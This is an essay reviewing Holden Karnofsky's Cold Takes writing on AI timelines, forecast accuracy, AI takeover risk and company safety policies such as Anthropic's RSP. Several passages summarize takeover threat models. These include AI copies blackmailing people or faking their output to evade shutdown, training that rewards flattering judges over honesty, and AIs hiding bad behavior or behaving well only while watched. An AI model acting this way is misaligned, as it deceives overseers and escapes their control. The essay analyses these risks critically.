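The upper-bound argument is good, but it only limits how late AI is likely to be and can't show that AI is far away. Karnofsky partly used the method for that too. One of his reasons for rejecting anything above 50% by 2036 was that there might not be enough computation by then to train on long tasks. He was more careful in his reply to Yudkowsky, where he said that someone with other reasons to expect AI soon shouldn't change their mind because of Cotra's report.

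Events so far support parts of both positions. No new paradigm has replaced the training of large neural networks, so Cotra's picture of how progress would happen has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky had guessed that scaling up the GPT design with 2021 training methods would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since added new kinds of training, so nobody has tested exactly that claim. But he also said that Cotra's dates were too late, and he seems to have been right.

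### Can anyone forecast decades ahead?

Some skeptics doubted all such forecasts, whatever the method. Karnofsky asked the forecasting group Arb Research to check what three famous science fiction writers had predicted in their nonfiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reported the results for predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, but the last column counts them as failures.

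| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books, though he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Other correct predictions were easy, and Karnofsky complained that Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. Arb could settle 17 of Heinlein's difficult predictions, of which one was right.

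The scoring is generous, since vague statements can come true in many ways, and a hit rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. The results still count against the view that long-range prediction is hopeless, but they are much less useful for judging whether to trust a particular date for AI. Karnofsky thought modern forecasts should do better because the forecasters had spent thousands of hours on them, practiced estimating probabilities and stated their uncertainty. That helps only if the model's inputs are sound, and one of Cotra's was close to a guess.

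### The input that went wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander examined the error in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had forecast spending and hardware prices well, so she more or less foresaw the data center boom. But she had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which made each computation about 3 times more useful every year, rather than the 1.3 times she had expected.

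Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something so broad. But later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones like matching the 2012 system.

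Companies also trained their models for longer, which the forecast had left out. In total, effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew 10.7 times a year instead of the forecast 3.6. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. In the simplified calculation above, raising algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 moves the date from 2047 to 2031, if someone is willing to spend $1 trillion by then.

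When Crox put the corrected figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander thinks this suggests the basic approach was sound, and the model is certainly better than one that fails even with the right inputs. But people corrected the inputs after seeing what happened, and computation is still the main obstacle in the model. The 2030 date doesn't deserve much more trust than the original 2050s one.

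The forecasters also came to expect transformative AI sooner. By 2022, Cotra's median forecast was 2040. By the time Karnofsky took leave in 2023, he thought transformative AI might come within the decade.

### How close is AI to doing the research?

Karnofsky's forecast was about PASTA, meaning AI that could do all the work of science. AI in 2026 can't do that, but it already does a good deal of the work in one field, AI research.

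METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original version of METR's chart showed this length doubling every four months. Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that time horizons were in the range of hours and had nearly reached a day. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and were getting harder to measure. The trend is more reliable than the exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.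 The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around 2024, when companies released models trained to reason before answering, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR also tried some of those harder-to-check tasks. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scientists have to decide what is worth studying next, so weak judgment is a serious handicap for them.

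The models are useful to researchers anyway. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes its main conclusions: capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

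Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, said the findings had moved him strongly toward expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting progress to keep accelerating afterward. A doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computers for experiments will hold AI researchers back. The shortage could still slow research later, when far more AI labor competes for the same machines. Even after full automation of AI research, other sciences, with their slow physical experiments, would still need to be automated.

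### What can be scored so far

It is fairly clear that the 2060 median was too late, although nobody can prove it wrong until transformative AI arrives or 2060 passes. The model's most important input was too low, and progress since then has been faster than the model implied. Karnofsky suspected in 2021 that the method tended to give dates that were too late, but his adjustment for the burden of proof made his own estimate even later.

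The 2036 figure is harder to judge because "more than 10%" is compatible with either outcome, and he also said he could sympathize with 40–50%. One common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of exactly 10% scores 0.81 if transformative AI comes by 2036 and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The two-thirds chance by 2100 could turn out right at any time, but nobody can count it as a miss before the century ends.

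## What did the later posts ask people to do, and what came of it?

At first Karnofsky mostly told readers not to rush. He closed the "Most Important Century" series in September 2021 with *Call to Vigilance*, a title he chose over "call to action" because it was so unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. He suggested learning about AI and policy, moving toward a relevant career when a chance came up, and filling in a form so that he and his colleagues could later find people with useful skills.

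By January 2023 he was calling these "pretty lame suggestions" in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. Within a month he had published advice for people with an audience, job seekers, AI companies and governments. It depends on an account of the danger that he had set out in several posts since 2022.

### How AI could win, and why it might try

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks whether AI would succeed if it attacked people, leaving aside why it would attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI so intelligent that it could hack computers everywhere, manipulate people and invent new weapons. Karnofsky thinks AIs no smarter than people could also win if there were enough of them.

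His estimate adapts figures from the biological anchors report, for AI that arrives around 2036. Training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations. Running one copy, which can do whatever a person working remotely can do, takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computation used for training is therefore enough to run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, later described millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Together they would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people, which is fairly close to Karnofsky's estimate.

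Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging the servers, but he thinks the AIs could persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or fake their output so that a company believed they were still working for it.

A more serious objection is that many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so no single system could take over. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs doesn't protect people if the AIs work together against them. His argument depends on this cooperation, but he hardly explains it. He says in a footnote that AIs could coordinate in many ways, such as by emailing each other. They could surely communicate, but it is much less clear why systems built by rival companies, with different aims, would trust each other enough to revolt together. His reply is more convincing for copies of a single model, which would probably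 share the same aims and could number in the hundreds of millions.

Karnofsky turns to motive in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* He uses "aim" only in the sense that a chess computer aims for checkmate when it picks moves that lead there. Developers train AI by trial and error, and human judges reward the answers they think are good, but judges make mistakes. Karnofsky imagines that one of his own posts, on gender relations before agriculture, is wrong, and that he marks down an AI for correctly saying so. An AI in training could learn either to answer honestly or to say whatever the judge will believe. If the judge is right about 95 questions out of 100, to use a made-up number, honest answers earn 95 good marks and pleasing answers earn 100, so the training favors pleasing the judge.

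Training could leave AI with other unintended aims. Avoiding being switched off and controlling the world would help with almost any ambitious aim, so an AI could push people aside without hating them. Karnofsky concludes that disaster is likely by default, assuming companies race ahead without any specific countermeasures. He also notes that estimates of the overall risk range from about 1% to about 99%.

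The weakest step in the argument is from pleasing a judge to wanting to control the world, since an AI could learn to flatter people without caring about anything beyond the next answer. To support this step, Karnofsky also assumes that developers will keep training AI to be more autonomous, creative and ambitious. That was a good guess about what companies would want. He doesn't settle whether this training produces lasting aims that conflict with people's, which is a question for experiments.

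### Why tests might not catch it

Karnofsky wishes AI safety were like car safety, where a test crash gives a pretty good idea of what will happen in a real one. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* he gives four reasons why a good test result might mean little:

- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** Training may teach AI to hide bad behavior rather than stop it. Armstrong seemed unusually clean for years while he ran a sophisticated doping program.
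- **The King Lear problem.** AI may behave well only while people are in charge. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave up his throne.
- **The lab mice problem.** In 2022, AI was not advanced enough to show the behavior that researchers most wanted to study, so they were like doctors who could experiment only on mice.
- **The first contact problem.** Nobody has any experience of dealing with something far more capable than people.

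The King Lear problem is the hardest to solve with more testing. Karnofsky compared it to the case of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to control emissions fully only in laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Inspectors can test a car on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does. He had some hope that researchers would learn to read an AI's aims directly from its inner workings.

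The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2023) posted a response to a draft, arguing that the analogies missed the main difficulty. An AI trained never to learn that the Earth is round wouldn't need to plot in secret, like Lear's daughters, to find out. As it got smarter, it would get better at piecing the truth together from hints. In the same way, an AI might work out that deceiving people is useful, and developers couldn't easily prevent this without making it less intelligent. If that is right, a model could pass every test without deceiving anyone, and people would still learn little from the results about its successor.

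### Racing through a minefield

Even a company that takes all this seriously faces what Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, calls the deployment problem. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let someone less careful deploy powerful AI first. Karnofsky hopes cautious developers will together stay powerful enough to contain incautious ones. They would have to put more into safety and security than the market rewards, warn others about dangers, and use safe AI for tasks such as fixing security holes. He finds the prospect nerve-wracking even if safe AI takes only 10% more effort than dangerous AI, because so many developers might not make the extra effort.

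He also describes two companies that would both love to slow down but race because each fears the other. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he strongly rejected the idea that everyone in the actual AI race wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. He also thought humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but he still gave roughly even odds of things going well.

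Almost any AI company can use the minefield argument to justify its own work. Karnofsky warned in a footnote that developers could easily convince themselves that their own systems were safer than everyone else's. Safety standards were partly an answer to this, because they would give outsiders something to check.

### What Karnofsky asked of companies

Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* on 20 February 2023. He asked the leading companies to:

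- prioritize alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as intended, and find ways to work with outside researchers;
- protect their models from theft better than commercial incentives would require;
- help write safety standards, by saying which abilities would make a system dangerous and what they would do on finding them;
- avoid hype and unnecessary acceleration, with fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers";
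- set up governance that leaves them legally free to put humanity ahead of profit;
- decide in advance how to handle extreme situations, including when they would stop training more powerful models;
- choose employees and investors who would accept costly decisions;
- make public or internal commitments about such decisions, which should "generally be non-binding" because the future is so hard to predict.

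The companies also had to succeed commercially, or they would have little influence. Karnofsky called this a tightrope, since a company that avoids publicity will find it harder to recruit and raise money. He wasn't certain that speeding up AI development was bad. Building AI sooner might mean that a better government controlled it, and there would be less computing power to run huge numbers of copies. But he thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and the work on safety had barely begun.

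He was less enthusiastic about some things that companies presented as public benefits. He did not think that stopping models from producing pornography did much about the largest risks, and he worried that releasing models openly would make standards harder to enforce. He also thought companies generally shouldn't try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, Sam Ward agreed with almost everything else but objected to this last point, arguing that the technology industry's habit of playing down government was a poor fit for AGI.

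### What he asked of governments and individuals

Karnofsky explained his reluctance four days later in *How major governments can help with the most important century*. He was nervous about most ways governments could get involved. Nobody knew much about the situations rules would have to cover, and governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that officials would mostly want to build powerful AI before other countries did.

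His first request was therefore to avoid premature action, including any increase in research to make AI more capable. He wanted governments to hire and train people who understood the largest risks, and to find out how advanced AI was in other countries. With good intelligence, they could spot a dangerous project abroad, or avoid racing against one that didn't exist. He also suggested they fund alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, help companies with security, build relationships with leading researchers, and keep their options open for regulation. Voters could help by not putting "terrible people in power". On the guide page Cold Takes on AI, he said he hoped to publish more policy ideas in the coming months, but the blog fell quiet instead.

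He thought the best opportunities for individuals were full-time jobs. *Jobs that can help with the most important century* covers safety research, information security, government, politics and forecasting, among others. He thought one more good person in security might help as much as one more in alignment. He recommended some jobs, including writing safety standards, only to people who could work with very little guidance, because the field was so new.

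He was more ambivalent about ordinary jobs at AI companies. A careful company might do a lot of good, but its employees would also be speeding up AI, and he called the view that they do more harm than good "a pretty reasonable take." Two years later he took a job at an AI company. He advised people not to rush into a job that suited them poorly, and not to think of themselves as heroes. He suggested that those who weren't ready to change careers could save money, learn more about AI and keep their options open.

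People could also talk about AI, but this could backfire. It is easier to convince someone that AI will be powerful than that building it quickly is dangerous. A listener who hears only the first part may decide to help the right country or company build it as fast as possible. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen in several significant cases, though he gave no examples. He asked people to explain in detail how AI could turn on its builders, and to spread the message that developers must show a system is safe before deploying it.

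### What happened to safety standards

Of these proposals, Karnofsky followed up most on safety standards. He expected that once the leading companies made commitments, newer ones would feel pressure to follow, and governments would eventually turn the commitments into laws and treaties. He worked on safety standards from March 2023, and also advised METR. In a job list he posted in January 2024, he described a sequence in which testers look for dangerous abilities, a bad result triggers protective measures, and development stops if nobody can make it safe. He wrote that companies policing themselves would not be enough in the long run.

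Anthropic published its first RSP in September 2023, promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI, a research group on AI governance, it was the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is close to what Karnofsky had hoped for. He may well have influenced the first RSP, since he was working on the same problem at the time, but that doesn't show he wrote it. GovAI names him as the leader of version 3 only, and he joined Anthropic 16 months after the first version came out.

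He did support the idea publicly. In his 2023 post "We're Not Ready", he argued that even people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could agree to pause under specified conditions. He hoped this wider agreement would lead to regulation.

Version 3, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, drops the promise to pause. Anthropic still commits to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do, but the stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. In return, the company promises a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. The reports will also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks, but the goals are not "hard commitments". Anthropic will also try to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and don't cost much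 more.

Anthropic mainly argues, as in the minefield analogy, that if it stops while others continue, less careful companies will take the lead. It also says the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger huge costs or a pause. Karnofsky defended the change in his commentary, writing that regulation strong enough to solve the problem didn't look likely.

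Many readers on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, were angry. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Critics argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Another commenter thought Anthropic should be loudly asking for regulation rather than treating the lack of political support as a given.

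Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own. But he said he had always expected a policy this new to change fundamentally, and that his own writing had relied on commitments leading to government action. In a report from his time at the Carnegie Endowment, he had suggested that companies include an "escape clause" in case a rival without similar commitments got close to overtaking them. Anthropic's original policy included an escape clause only for an extreme emergency, and the second version widened it to cover any competitor about to reach a danger level without equivalent protections. The critic who complained about the employees accepted that Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent.

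Version 3 is consistent with Karnofsky's 2023 advice against binding commitments, but it fits less well with his reasons for wanting commitments at all. He had written that once a company promised not to deploy unsafe systems, people inside it would find it hard to deploy them. He had also said that developers shouldn't decide on their own to release potentially dangerous systems. Under version 3, Anthropic can publish a report concluding that the risk is too high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and still be following its policy.

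GovAI's reviewers also disliked the change at first, then came to see it as better than keeping a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't honor. That seems right in terms of honesty. But they point out that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work, and that if the problem is competition, the company should be pushing harder for regulation than it was in March 2026. In February 2023, Karnofsky had advised companies not to draw governments' attention to AI because he was worried about bad early rules. Within a year, he was calling for regulation. Still, three years after he gave that advice, the lack of strong rules was one of his main reasons for giving up the promise to pause.

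### Who read the blog, and what did it change?

The blog reached people outside effective altruism. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein told listeners about Cold Takes and called its argument "real mind expanding stuff." The Dwarkesh Podcast introduced the blog as one of the most interesting on the internet. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed Karnofsky several times, and one interview covered safety standards, information security, governments and careers much as the posts had. This attention doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind.

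Its use in teaching is somewhat better evidence, because the people who choose readings have many to pick from. The *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022) included "This could be the most important century" among its articles on global priorities. *Racing through a minefield* became a reading in the AI Safety Fundamentals course on governance, according to TYPE III AUDIO, which hosted the recordings. But people who sign up for such a course are already interested. Karnofsky believed meeting others who cared about these topics was one of the main things that led people into the work.

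The blog's effect on the priorities of effective altruism is even harder to judge. Open Philanthropy was acting on the idea before Karnofsky wrote it up, and its $30 million grant to OpenAI came years before Cold Takes opened. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, one day after Karnofsky began his winter run of posts on AI risk. Anyone who started to worry about AI that winter could have been reacting to either, and far more people used ChatGPT than read the blog.

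80,000 Hours is a useful test of the blog's influence because it decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, five years before the blog existed, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder. It was recommending Karnofsky's thesis by April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT was not the cause of its interest in the argument. But it made the 2025 decision two years after regular posting had stopped, when AI was advancing quickly and many people expected AGI much sooner than before. Cold Takes probably gave 80,000 Hours a better way to explain a priority it already had, and AI progress is a more likely reason for the change in 2025.
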